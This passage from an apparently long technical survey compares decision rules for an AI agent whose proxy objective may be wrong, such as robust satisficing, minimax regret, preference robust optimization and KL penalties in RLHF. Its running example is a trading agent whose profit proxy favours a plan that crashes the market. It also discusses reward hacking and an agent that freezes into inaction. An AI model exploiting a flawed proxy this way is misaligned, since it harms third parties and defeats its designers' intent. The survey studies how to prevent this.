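The designers can avoid this if they believe that the profit function overrates plans but never underrates them. Each plan's highest utility is then its score. The agent still picks X at $h = 1$, but it switches to C when $h$ reaches about 1.56, to B at 2 and to A at 4. Maximin also switches to B at 2 and to A at 4, but it abandons X at 0.78. Assuming one-sided errors is reasonable if the designers mainly fear that they left out harms, but the designers would have to justify the assumption.

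### Where worst cases and regret go wrong

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, study what they call *wild* predictions, which are usually accurate but have no useful bound on their error, as is common in machine learning. The provable bound may be so large that a guarantee based on it is empty.

Their main example is a company that has to place a hub to serve its customers. The cost is the average squared distance from the hub to the customers. If the company knew where its customers would be, it would put the hub at their average location. But it has only a predicted distribution of customer locations, which may differ from the true one by a Wasserstein distance of up to $\gamma$.

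Suppose the smallest circle around the service area has radius $R$. With the hub at the centre, an opponent can move a share $\gamma / 2R$ of the customers to the edge of the area. None of them moves further than $2R$, so this stays within the allowed distance. It brings the average cost to at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2R} \times R^2 = \frac{\gamma R}{2},$$

and no other location for the hub has a lower floor. If customers are on average 1 km from where the company predicted and $R$ is 100 km, it cannot promise a cost below 50. For an area ten times as wide the figure is 500, and for an unlimited area no finite promise is possible. In the instance that Kurtz and van Parys computed, the robust hub reaches the centre of the area at a radius of 0.25 and stays there at every larger radius, so beyond that point the prediction has no influence on the decision.

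Small uncertainty sets can have the opposite problem. In another test, the agent had to buy a required total quantity from 50 items with uncertain costs. The sets that gave the best balance between average and worst-case cost were so small that they contained none of the test scenarios, so the decisions' formal guarantees did not cover any case that occurred. With 50 items, the costs are very unlikely to all be close to their predicted values at once.

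In the hub example, using regret avoids the growing floor. For any distribution of customers, a hub's regret is the squared distance between the hub and the customers' average location, because the customers' spread adds the same cost wherever the hub is. The hub with the smallest maximum regret is therefore at the centre of the set of possible averages. In an unlimited area, that set is a disc centred on the predicted average, so the company puts the hub where it would have without any protection.

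In the bounded instance, the regret-based hub has a higher worst-case cost than the unprotected hub at every error level, including zero. Kurtz and van Parys explain that regret gives as much weight to the best case as to the worst. For example, suppose the trading agent can choose between C, with a true utility between 4 and 8, and a plan Y that scores 5 but could yield anything from 1 to 20. A maximizer takes C, which has the better score and the better worst case. The largest regret is 16 for C and 7 for Y, so minimax regret selects Y.

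### Satisficing choices are usually robust choices

Kurtz and van Parys show that the target rule, which seems to avoid both problems, often leads to a choice that ordinary worst-case optimization would also have made. They assume that the agent can blend options in any proportion, that cost is convex in the decision and concave in the unknown quantity, and that some technical conditions hold. At least one of the target rule's best choices is then also the worst-case choice for some radius. If cost is strictly concave in the unknown quantity, this is true of all the target rule's best choices.

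A graph of an option's worst-case cost against the error level shows why. The target rule uses a straight line from the target, with the lowest slope that keeps the option's cost curve on or below the line. The curve touches the line at some error level. If another option had a lower worst-case cost at that level, the agent could mix in a little of it, which would bring the curve below the line and allow a lower slope. The chosen option must therefore have the lowest worst-case cost at that error level. Unlike Sniedovich's conversion of info-gap into maximin, this result doesn't require changing the agent's payoff.

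In the hub example, a target 4% above the lowest predicted cost leads to the same hub as a robust radius of 0.1. In the four-plan example, a target of 3 leads to plan B, which is also the maximin choice for any error level between 2 and 4.

The result can fail when the agent cannot blend its options, and Kurtz and van Parys give a counterexample with three separate options. It can also fail with the trading plans. Suppose a fifth plan scores 4.5 and has a weight of 1.8. With a target of 4.5, the agent chooses it over C because its fragility is 1.8 and C's is 2. But C has a better worst case at every error level below 7.5, and B has a better one at every level above 0.625, so maximin would not select the fifth plan at any error level.

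*Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2022) reports that target-based solutions dominated those from distributionally robust optimization in numerical studies by Long and colleagues. Where the theorem applies, however, the robust rule with the right radius would reach decisions at least as good, so any advantage of the target rule has to come from a target being easier to set well than a radius.

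### What a target guarantees

There is some evidence that it is easier. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, set the target a fraction $\epsilon$ above the lowest average loss that any option achieves on the data. The guarantee then follows directly from the definition of fragility, because the true distribution $P^*$ is one of the distributions the condition covers:

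$$\text{true expected loss} \;\le\; \tau + k\, d(P^*, \hat P).$$

Suppose the lowest average loss on the data is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 10%, so the target is 11. If the chosen option has a fragility of 2 and the true distribution is 0.5 away from the data, its expected loss is at most 12. If the true distribution later moves 1 further away, the limit rises to 14. A distributionally robust agent would have needed a radius of at least 1.5 from the start to have any guarantee after the shift.

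Li and colleagues also show that if the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the state, the best achievable expected loss is at least $\tau/(1+\epsilon) - L\, d(P^*, \hat P)$. The fragility is never more than $L$, so the designers can bound the loss from above and below without solving a worst-case problem. The distance $d(P^*, \hat P)$ between the truth and the data still shrinks as slowly as it does for Wasserstein sets.

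In their simulated prediction task, the target rule did better than minimizing the average loss when data were scarce or conditions had shifted a lot, and slightly worse at larger $\epsilon$ when the shift was small. With the best settings, it was about as accurate as distributionally robust optimization. When settings were up to 15% away from the best ones, the squared error could reach 0.30 for the robust method but only 0.125 for the target rule. This advantage may depend on the problem, because Kurtz and van Parys found the target rule sensitive to the choice of target in their purchasing test.

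Designers who set a target still do not know how likely the agent is to miss it. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, bound this risk using a *conformal score*, which measures how far a forecast was from the true value. They compute the score for past cases that the forecasting model was not trained on. With 99 such cases, the next case's score will be no higher than the 95th smallest score at least 95% of the time, so that score serves as a threshold. If the threshold is 3 and the chosen option has a fragility of 2, its cost exceeds the target by more than 6 at most 5% of the time.

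The method works with any forecasting model, but the past cases and the next one must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Zhao and colleagues also prove, under convexity and related conditions, that each target corresponds to a reliability level. Designers can therefore start from an acceptable cost and find the reliability it implies, or the reverse. Fragility is then the price of robustness, the rate at which the worst-case cost rises as the radius grows.

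### Adversarial regret

Kurtz and van Parys propose a different benchmark. Ordinary regret compares an option with the best choice for someone who knew the truth. Their *adversarial regret* compares its worst case with the best worst case available to someone who knew only the size of the error. For the trading plans, this is

$$A(a, h) \;=\; \max_b \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}(h)} v(b, s) \;-\; \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}(h)} v(a, s).$$

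The formula uses only worst cases, so X's possible 40 no longer counts against the other plans. The agent then chooses the option that keeps this gap small at every error level the designers consider possible. In the simplest version, it minimizes the largest gap. For error levels from 0 to 6, the gaps include the following.

| Plan | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
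| A | 18 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 18 |
| B | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| C | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| X | 0 | 4 | 41 | 99 | 99 |

The agent picks C, which gives a true utility of 6. Maximin at $h = 6$ would have picked A, which gives 2. The designers need to know the upper limit only roughly, since the agent picks C for any limit between about 1.56 and 13.3. At every error level in the range, C's worst case is guaranteed to be within 14 of the best any plan could offer. In the hub example, the same rule keeps the gap below about 0.046 at every error level.

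Kurtz and van Parys guarantee only that no other available option has a smaller largest gap, and that gap may still be large. In an unlimited service area, the gap eventually exceeds any fixed number. They then let the permitted gap grow with the error, for instance in proportion to $(1+\gamma)^2$, and the designers must decide how fast it may grow. For one problem, estimating a quantity from data of unknown quality, they prove that the rule's error bound is at most about twice the bound available to someone who knew how bad the data were.

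The purchasing tests, which used simulated data for one type of problem, give the rule moderate support. With normally distributed costs, it balanced average and worst-case cost better than the other methods. Minimax regret did very badly except at small radii, where it made the same choice as using no protection. With heavy-tailed costs, some versions of the new rule had higher worst-case costs than most of the competing methods.

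These tests could not show a weakness that appears when the objective is misspecified. The gap at $h = 0$ is the profit the agent gives up according to the proxy, so the higher a bad plan's false score, the more profit the agent appears to lose by refusing it. If X scored more than 62.5 and nothing else changed, the agent would pick X. The target rule with a target of 3 and no limit on the error would still pick B.

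### A distance between utility functions

All these rules except minimax regret over a fixed list need some measure of how far the truth could be from the estimate. For customers' locations, the measure can be distance in kilometres. It is less clear how to measure the distance between two utility functions.

Adding up the differences across all options can give a misleading distance. Doubling every profit score changes the four scores by a total of 32 but leaves every choice the same. Lowering X's score from 20 to 5 changes the total by only 15 but makes a maximizer switch to C. A useful distance should ignore changes that don't affect the ranking and give more weight to plans whose scores the designers distrust. The error weights do the second, but the designers had to supply them.

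Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to a wrong reward function using a sum of differences. They train language models to give answers that score well on a reward model, which is itself trained to predict people's preferences. For each prompt, the true rewards may differ from the predicted ones by a total of $\delta$, and the language model can spread its probability over several answers. If answer $i$ has predicted reward $S_i$ and probability $\pi_i$, the largest regret is

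$$\delta + \max_i\, (S_i - \delta \pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i S_i.$$

In the worst case, the whole error falls on a single answer that has a high predicted reward and a low probability, and that answer is better than predicted. Guarding against this raises the probability of high-scoring answers that the model would otherwise rarely give. The experiments used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human preferences. The best gold score was 1.43 with this method, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods and 0.79 for worst-case optimization over the same kind of set.

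Regret therefore did much better in this setting than worst-case choice, which seems to have discarded useful information in the reward model's ranking. The trading agent's ranking is wrong, however, and if the agent can choose at random among the four plans, the regret rule makes it take X every time for any $\delta$ up to 14. At $\delta = 120$, just enough to include the truth, it still takes X 35% of the time. As $\delta$ grows further, the probabilities approach 25% for each plan. Spreading the probability helps when errors are scattered over many answers, but it still leaves some chance of choosing a single disastrous one.

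Conformal calibration could in principle supply the missing scale. The designers would need to know the true utility of every plan available in a set of past decisions, including plans like X that nobody carried out, so a record of what traders did and earned would not be enough. The agent's next decision would also have to resemble the past ones, which is doubtful if the agent searches more widely than the traders did.

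Designers who can write down a few complete utility functions can use minimax regret without specifying a distance. Suppose the list contains the profit function and the market regulator's function, which agrees with profit on A, B and C but gives X a score of -80. C has a maximum regret of 14, which occurs if profit is the right measure, and X has a maximum regret of 86, which occurs if the regulator's function is right. The agent therefore picks C. It would still do so if the regulator subtracted a constant from every plan's utility, because regret depends only on differences within one function.

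But the choice does depend on the units. If the designers recorded profit in units a hundredth of the size, C's largest regret would be 1,400 and X's would still be 86, so the agent would pick X. Before using the rule, somebody has to decide how much profit is worth one unit on the regulator's scale.

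## Choosing by the worst plausible utility function

Minimax regret compares each plan with the best alternative under every utility function on the designers' list. Maximin can use the same list but looks only at each plan's lowest score. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of utility functions the designers find plausible, the agent solves

$$\max_a \; \min_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}[U(a)],$$

where the average covers anything uncertain about the plan's outcome. If the set contains the profit function and the market regulator's function, the lowest scores are 2, 4 and 6 for plans A, B and C, and -80 for X. The agent picks C, and the designers don't have to give X a special error weight. If the true utility function belongs to the set, the chosen plan's true expected utility is at least its lowest score.

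### Averaging over utility functions

A Bayesian would instead give each utility function a probability and maximize the average. If the regulator's function has probability $q$, the average score of X is

$$20(1 - q) - 80q = 20 - 100q,$$

and C scores 6 under both functions. The agent therefore picks X whenever $q$ is below 14%. At 10%, X averages 10, and an agent that trusts the prior has no reason to turn it down. Any further caution has to come from risk aversion or from distrust of the prior.

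Even mild risk aversion can change the choice. Suppose the agent ranks plans by the average of $-e^{-v/\lambda}$, which is also the formula for multiplier preferences. At $q = 10\%$, it switches to C once $\lambda$ falls below about 137.

*Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates distrust of the prior with a shopper choosing between two jackets. She rates the first 0.9 in some moods and 0.4 in others, and always rates the second 0.5. If she is in the favourable mood at least half the time, the first jacket averages at least 0.65 and she should buy it. If nothing is known about her moods, the rule uses the first jacket's worst rating, 0.4, and she should buy the second. Hu and colleagues find it more reasonable to use information about her moods when her past choices are available. Similarly,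 if the trading agent's designers think $q$ is between 5% and 25%, the average score of X could be as low as -5, and an agent that compares options by their lowest average picks C. Worst-case choice over utility functions is the extreme version, in which $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1.

An early example from AI combines Bayesian learning with worst-case choice. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the observation that designers write a reward function with particular training environments in mind. The agent treats this function $\tilde U$ as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designers were likely to choose $\tilde U$ if the resulting behaviour $\xi$ does well in the training environment $M$ by the standard of the true function $U$:

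$$P(\tilde U \mid U, M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,U(\xi) \mid \tilde U, M\,]\big).$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good the designers are at choosing. The agent combines this with a prior to get a probability for each candidate $U$.

In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot crosses a landscape to reach a target. The designers' training maps contain grass and dirt but no lava, so their reward function gives no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. If lava is equally likely to be worth -10 or +10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximizes the average will cross it to save a single step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample reward functions and choose the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest, so it goes around the lava. The robot must still be able to tell lava from grass.

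### Building the set from choices

Operations researchers have a more systematic way to build the set of plausible utility functions, called *preference robust optimization*. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021) describes it as the counterpart of distributionally robust optimization for uncertainty about preferences rather than probabilities.

Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, ask people to choose between lotteries. They keep every utility function that agrees with the answers and satisfies some shape conditions, such as risk aversion, instead of fitting just one. The agent then picks the option with the highest worst-case expected utility across these functions. Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave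 choice functions*, summarize a related method by Hu and Mehrotra, who also allow upper and lower bounds on the function's values and slopes at chosen points.

Each answer gives a simple constraint. If someone prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$, every function in the set must satisfy

$$\sum_z p(z)\, U(z) \;\ge\; \sum_z q(z)\, U(z).$$

This is linear in the unknown values $U(z)$, so a computer can often find the worst case with linear programming.

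For example, suppose the trading agent's designers are sure that A is worth 2 and C is worth 6, but do not know the utility $x$ of plan X. B's profit is halfway between those of A and C. The designers believe that more profit from ordinary trading is better, so B is worth between 2 and 6. If they are also risk-averse about such profits, B is worth at least 4.

The designers then answer two questions. Asked to choose between plan A for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of C and a 10% chance of X, they choose A. When the chance of X is only 2%, they choose the lottery. The answers imply

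$$2 \ge 0.9 \times 6 + 0.1x \;\Rightarrow\; x \le -34, \qquad 2 \le 0.98 \times 6 + 0.02x \;\Rightarrow\; x \ge -194.$$

The true value of -100 lies between these limits. The worst case for X is -194, so the agent picks C. The first answer alone would have led to the same choice, since it makes X worse than C under every function in the set. The agent therefore avoids the plan given only a rough judgement that a 10% chance of a crash is too high.

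The second answer matters for plans that carry a small risk. Suppose plan F earns 10 but has a 3% chance of turning into plan X. Its expected utility is $9.7 + 0.03x$, which could be from 3.88 to 8.68. The agent picks C because C's worst case is 6, which is higher than F's 3.88. But with the true value of $x$, F is worth 6.7, so the agent gives up 0.7 by choosing C.

All of this depends on how the questions describe X. If they describe it only as a plan that earns 20, the lottery with a 10% chance of X will seem to be worth 7.4, and the designers will accept it. The agent will then conclude that $x$ is at least -34. A shape condition can cause the same mistake. Preference robust optimization usually assumes that more money is never worse. If the designers apply this assumption to every plan's profit, X is worth at least as much as C under every function in the set, so the agent has no reason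 to avoid X.

### Maxmin under risk and cautious expected utility

*Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for someone to act as if they ranked each lottery by its lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions. The result is similar to Gilboa and Schmeidler's for sets of probabilities. The preferences must be convex, meaning that mixing two equally good lotteries never gives a worse one. For example, suppose one plan is worth 8 under one utility function and 0 under another, and a second plan is worth 0 and 8. Each plan has a worst case of 0, but tossing a coin between them has an expected utility of 4 under both functions.

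Cerreia‐Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, measure a lottery's value in money rather than utility. A lottery's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that is as good as the lottery. A 50% chance of 100 has a certainty equivalent of 50 for someone whose utility is proportional to money, and 25 for someone whose utility is the square root of money. A cautious agent that considers both functions plausible uses the smaller figure, so it prefers a sure 30 to the lottery.

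Their main condition is *negative certainty independence*. As Wu and Xu (2022) explain in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, if a sure amount is not enough to make someone give up a lottery, it is still not enough after both options are mixed in the same way with a third lottery. Ordinary expected utility theory also requires the reverse, that a preference for the sure amount survives the mixing. The weaker condition allows for the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour sure things more strongly than expected utility theory permits. A sure amount has the same certainty equivalent under every utility function, so doubt about the function lowers the value of risky options only. In later work, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) use the same kind of caution to explain other departures from expected utility.

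This is a drawback for the trading agent. If its designers describe outcomes only as amounts of money, X gives a sure 20, which is worth 20 under every utility function in the set, so the agent chooses X and crashes the market.

An agent that chooses by the worst case over its utility functions can also abandon its plans. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and a fair coin is about to be tossed. If it lands heads, the agent will choose between a cautious trade worth 2 under both functions and a bold trade worth 5 under the first and 1 under the second. If it lands tails, the agent gets something worth 0 under the first and 6 under the second. Before the toss, planning the cautious trade gives averages of 1 and 4 under the two functions, and planning the bold trade gives 2.5 and 3.5. The agent plans the bold trade because its lower average is 2.5 rather than 1. After heads, the cautious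 trade has a worst case of 2 and the bold trade has a worst case of 1, so the agent makes the cautious trade instead.

Liu and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind for problems with several stages. They prove that, under some conditions on the set, the inconsistency disappears if the worst utility function can differ from state to state. In the coin example, the cautious plan is then worth $(2 + 0)/2 = 1$ before the toss and the bold plan is worth $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$, so the agent is cautious both times.

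### Utility has no natural scale

Suppose act $a$ is worth 1 under one utility function and 5 under another, and act $b$ is worth 3 and 2. The worst cases are 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so the agent picks $b$. Dividing the second function by 10 doesn't change how it ranks the acts or any lotteries over them, but the worst cases become 0.5 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, so the agent picks $a$. As Wu and Xu point out, $u$ and $100u$ represent the same preferences, so the choice depends on a scale factor that has no meaning in expected utility theory.

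Averaging has the same problem. With a 25% chance that the regulator's function is right, X averages -5 and the agent picks C. If the regulator's scores are divided by ten, X averages 13 and C about 4.7, so the agent picks X.

The usual reply is to normalize the functions. Hu and Mehrotra, Hu and colleagues, and many others scale every utility function to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. This removes the arbitrary units but makes the result depend on which outcomes are the best and worst. Suppose the designers normalize over the available plans, and then somebody adds plan G, which earns a profit of 1 and scores -10,000 under the regulator's function.

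| Plan | Profit | Regulator | Worst case | Profit, with G | Regulator, with G | Worst case, with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| G | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without G, the agent picks C. When G is available, C and X score almost the same on the regulator's normalized function, so the agent picks X and crashes the market, even though neither function ranks G highest. Normalizing over a fixed list of outcomes avoids this dependence on the available plans, but someone then has to decide how bad the worst outcome on the list should be.

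Haskell and colleagues subtract a benchmark's utility from each option's utility before taking the worst case, which removes the arbitrary zero point but not the arbitrary unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also subtract a baseline from each sampled reward function. If an option's worst difference from the benchmark is at least zero, the option is at least as good as the benchmark under every function in the set. This test does not depend on units, because multiplying a function by a positive number does not change the sign of a difference. If the benchmark is plan C, X has differences of 14 and -86, so it fails the test in any units.

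Certainty equivalents solve the problem of units more completely, and one version of Armbruster and Delage's model maximizes the worst-case certainty equivalent. For the trading agent, the designers can define a plan's certainty equivalent as the profit that, without a crash, would be exactly as good as the plan. For X, this is 20 under the profit function and a loss of 80 under the regulator's. For C, it is 6 under both. Dividing the regulator's function by 10 changes none of these figures, so the agent picks C whatever units the functions use.

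This method requires every function in the set to assign some value to ordinary profit, and it gives the most influence to the functions that assign it the least. If a function assigns -80 to a crash and only 0.001 to each unit of profit, it treats a crash as being as bad as losing 80,000 units of profit. With that function in the set, the agent will refuse plans with even a tiny chance of a crash.

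### When the agent does nothing

A set can be so wide that the agent never acts. Suppose that for every function $U$ in the set, the function $-U$ is also in it, because the designers have no idea which outcomes are good and which are bad. For any plan, either $U$ or $-U$ gives a score of zero or less, so

$$\min_{U \in \mathcal{U}} U(a) \;\le\; 0 \quad \text{for every plan } a.$$

Suppose the set contains only the profit function and its negative, and doing nothing is worth zero under both. No plan can then have a worst case above zero. The other plans have worst cases of -2, -4, -6 and -20, so the agent does nothing.

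The designers can easily avoid this set by saying that they prefer C to doing nothing, which rules out every function that gives C a negative score. The set from the lottery questions also lacks this symmetry, because it fixes the utilities of A and C at 2 and 6.

But the same thing can happen without perfect symmetry. Suppose the agent in the original example with error weights can also do nothing, for a guaranteed utility of zero. It will do nothing at every $h$ above 4, because all four plans then have negative worst cases. The set includes the true utility function only if $h$ is at least 6, so a set wide enough to include it makes the agent useless, although plan C would have given it a utility of 6.

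Some would accept this caution for the sake of safety, but it is less attractive when doing nothing is itself harmful, for instance if the agent already holds shares that are losing value. Hu and colleagues mention work by Vayanos and colleagues that uses worst-case regret to reduce such over-caution. With the trading plans, however, minimax regret can also lead the agent to choose X.

### Asking more questions

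Narrowing the set with more information does not have this drawback. The agent refused plan F, which has a 3% chance of a crash, because $x$ could have been as low as -194. Suppose the designers answer a third question, comparing plan A with a lottery that has a 3.5% chance of X. The lottery is truly worth 2.29, so they prefer it, and their answer raises the lower limit on $x$ to about -108. The worst case for F is then 6.45, so the agent picks F over C.

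In *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed a way to choose the questions. They approximate the unknown utility function with straight segments, so that each possible function is a point in a many-sided region. Each question compares a sure amount with a lottery, and the answer cuts off part of the region. They look for questions whose cut passes through the region's *analytic center*, so that either answer removes a substantial part. The analytic center is the point that maximizes the product of the distances to the region's sides.

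In one test with a simulated decision maker, utilities ran from 0 to 1. At the point of greatest uncertainty, the gap between the highest and lowest possible utility was 0.99 after 10 questions, 0.42 after 50 and 0.29 after 100. But the function at the center of the region was off by at most about 0.06 after 50 questions. The utility function depended on a single number and the simulated answers were consistent, so real designers may need many more questions to describe everything they care about.

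Zhang and colleagues therefore also shrink the set without asking any questions. They treat the center as the best estimate and reduce how far the worst function can be from it. One version holds some segments at their central values and leaves the others free. The other reduces all the ranges more gradually, by different proportions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both versions can exclude the true utility function, but they expect the gradual one to reduce this risk.

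Plan F shows the risk of the same idea. After two questions, $x$ lies between -194 and -34. If the designers shrink this range around its center, -114, to a tenth of its width, it runs from -122 to -106, the worst case for F is 6.04, and the agent picks F. The range now excludes the true value of -100, which is harmless here because a crash is less bad than the agent assumes. But if a crash were really worth -150, F would be worth only 5.2, less than both the calculated worst case of 6.04 and the 6 from plan C.

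When Zhang and colleagues shrank the set of plausible utility functions in their portfolio test, the worst-case utility rose steadily. It could hardly have fallen, because the worst case was taken over fewer functions, so the rise is not evidence of a better decision.

### When the true utility function is outside the set

The guarantee also holds when the true utility function is outside the set but is a weighted average of functions in it, because an average is never lower than its lowest part. The designers can therefore list profit and market stability as separate functions without deciding how to weight them. With the earlier scores for these two considerations, X has a worst case of -220, so the agent picks C even if the designers would have given stability a weight of zero. A chi-squared or KL set could not lead to this choice if stability started with a weight of zero.

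The agent has no comparable remedy when every function in the set omits the same consideration. If plan C misleads customers, for example, the agent still chooses it, and won't discover the problem by asking more questions unless someone mentions the customers.

A wrong answer can also remove the true utility function from the set. If the designers misjudge the 10% lottery and accept it, the agent concludes that $x$ is at least -34, and no later answer can restore the true value of -100. The agent then values plan F at 8.68 or more, though it is really worth 6.7. Contradictory answers leave the set empty. If the shopper prefers one jacket today and the other tomorrow, no single utility function fits both answers. Hu and colleagues address this by treating her utility function as random and putting the uncertainty set around its distribution.

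### Partial orderings

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley questions whether a true utility function exists at all. He starts from results in population ethics, where philosophers have found sets of appealing principles that no single ranking can satisfy. Together, the principles rank three possible worlds in a loop, with the second better than the first, the third better than the second, and the first better than the third.

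He proposes a *partial ordering* that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two comparisons in the loop must stay open, because if the second world is better than the first and the third is better than the second, the third must be better than the first, which settles the remaining comparison.

Eckersley proves a similar result for an agent that assigns probabilities to different rankings. In a loop of $n + 1$ comparisons, the agent must give at least one violation a probability of at least $1/(n+1)$, which is one third for three worlds. The bound also follows from a short argument. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle in the loop, so the $n + 1$ probabilities of violation add up to at least 1.

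A set of utility functions gives a partial ordering, in which one plan is better than another only if every function gives it higher utility. Under the profit function and the regulator's function, C is better than B, B is better than A, and X is unranked against all three. This ordering does not depend on the units, because rescaling a function does not change its ranking.

The agent still has to choose between C and X. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and he admits that none is ideal. Asking seems the best of these for the trading agent, provided the human learns about the crash. Choosing at random would cause a crash half the time. When the agent has a probability for each utility function being right, he suggests it could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a large enough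 margin, and ask a human otherwise. But if the profit function has a 90% chance of being right, X has a 90% chance of being best, so the agent may take X without asking, no matter how bad X would be in the other 10% of cases.

Cerreia‐Vioglio and colleagues derive cautious expected utility from the same starting point. Their agent keeps every ranking that is the same under all its utility functions. If some of them rank a lottery above a sure amount and others rank it below, the agent takes the sure amount. Worst-case choice can therefore be a way to act on a partial ordering when nobody can answer questions.

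Eckersley also conjectures, without proving it, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to take power away from others, because they would be less sure that others were in the way.

### Training a policy against the worst utility function

An agent with four plans can check the worst case of each. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which improves its behaviour by trial and error, has far too many possible *policies* (rules for choosing an action in each state) to check individually. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes methods to train one policy against a set of utility functions.

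They evaluate a policy by its *occupancy measure* $\lambda_\theta$, the share of time it spends in each pair of state and action, with less weight on later times. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up a reward for each pair. A "general" utility can depend on the occupancy measure in other ways, for instance by rewarding a policy for spreading its time over many states. In terms of costs instead of benefits, the problem is

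$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\xi \in \Xi} \; f_\xi(\lambda_\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, $\xi$ for those in the utility function, and $\Xi$ is usually a ball around an estimate of $\xi$. The framework also includes policies with safety limits. If the designers set a maximum for some harm, the opponent chooses how heavily to penalize going over it.

The first algorithm alternates between adjusting $\xi$ to maximize the current policy's cost and adjusting the policy to reduce that worst cost. Liu and colleagues prove that this approaches a *first-order stationary point*, where no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement in the worst case. The average squared size of the remaining slope falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, apart from errors in estimating the slopes and finding the worst $\xi$. The theorem requires the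 cost to be strongly concave in $\xi$, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. An ordinary set of reward functions does not meet this condition by itself, because it makes the cost linear in $\xi$.

Without concavity, the alternating updates to the policy and utility function can cycle without converging. The second algorithm therefore penalizes large moves away from the current policy and utility function and looks one step ahead before each update. It also approaches a stationary point, at a rate of $\log K / K$, if the slopes satisfy a further condition that keeps the updates from leading away from at least one solution.

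A stationary point is not necessarily a safe policy or even the best available one. Suppose a policy picks X with probability $p$ and C otherwise, and a single number $\theta$ sets $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. Its worst-case utility over the profit function and the regulator's function is $6 - 86p$, and the slope with respect to $\theta$ is

$$-86\,p\,(1 - p).$$

At $p = 0.9999$ the slope is only about -0.009, so the policy is very close to a stationary point even though it almost always crashes the market. With enough further training it would move away, but a small slope alone does not show that training has found a good policy. Liu and colleagues, however, describe a guarantee of reaching the global optimum when the problem is small enough to optimize the occupancy measure directly.

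Their two experiments test convergence rather than safety. One used a small artificial environment. In the other, they trained Pythia-70m, a very small language model, to be helpful within a limit on harmful answers. The training objective fell and then levelled off, as the theory predicts, but this does not measure how often the trained model gives harmful answers.

A policy with the best possible worst case would be protected only against the utility functions in $\Xi$. Liu and colleagues discuss a traffic system whose designers use average speed in place of commuting time. They model such errors by letting the features in the utility function drift. Each feature is a weighted combination of fixed base measurements, and the opponent can change the weights but cannot add a measurement. If a trading system records profit and trading volume but has no measurement that reflects a crash, no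 choice of weights will make the trained policy avoid one.

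## Penalties for departing from known behaviour

Designers who trust some existing behaviour can guard against a wrong proxy without listing the possible utility functions. Suppose human traders have chosen among the four plans for years, with acceptable results on the whole. An agent that acts much as they do should also get acceptable results, even if its proxy is wrong. The designers can take the traders' choices as the reference behaviour and subtract from the agent's score a penalty that grows as its choices depart from theirs.

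Developers of language models penalize departures from known behaviour in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), when they train a language model to score well on a reward model of people's preferences. The reference behaviour is that of the language model before this training. The reward model usually learned from answers like those the original model gives, so its scores are probably most accurate for such answers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: to stabilize training, keep the text fluent and reduce reward hacking.

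### The penalized score

Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the agent takes option $a$, $\pi_0(a)$ the probability under the reference behaviour, and $S(a)$ the score. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_0),$$

where KL is the same divergence as before, now between two distributions over actions. A large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. (Some papers multiply the divergence by $\beta$ instead, which reverses its meaning.) The best policy is

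$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta S(a)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta S}\big]}.$$

This is the exponential reweighting from distributionally robust optimization with the sign reversed, since the agent moves probability towards high scores instead of an opponent moving it towards bad states. Substituting the policy back gives a penalized score of $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta S}]$.

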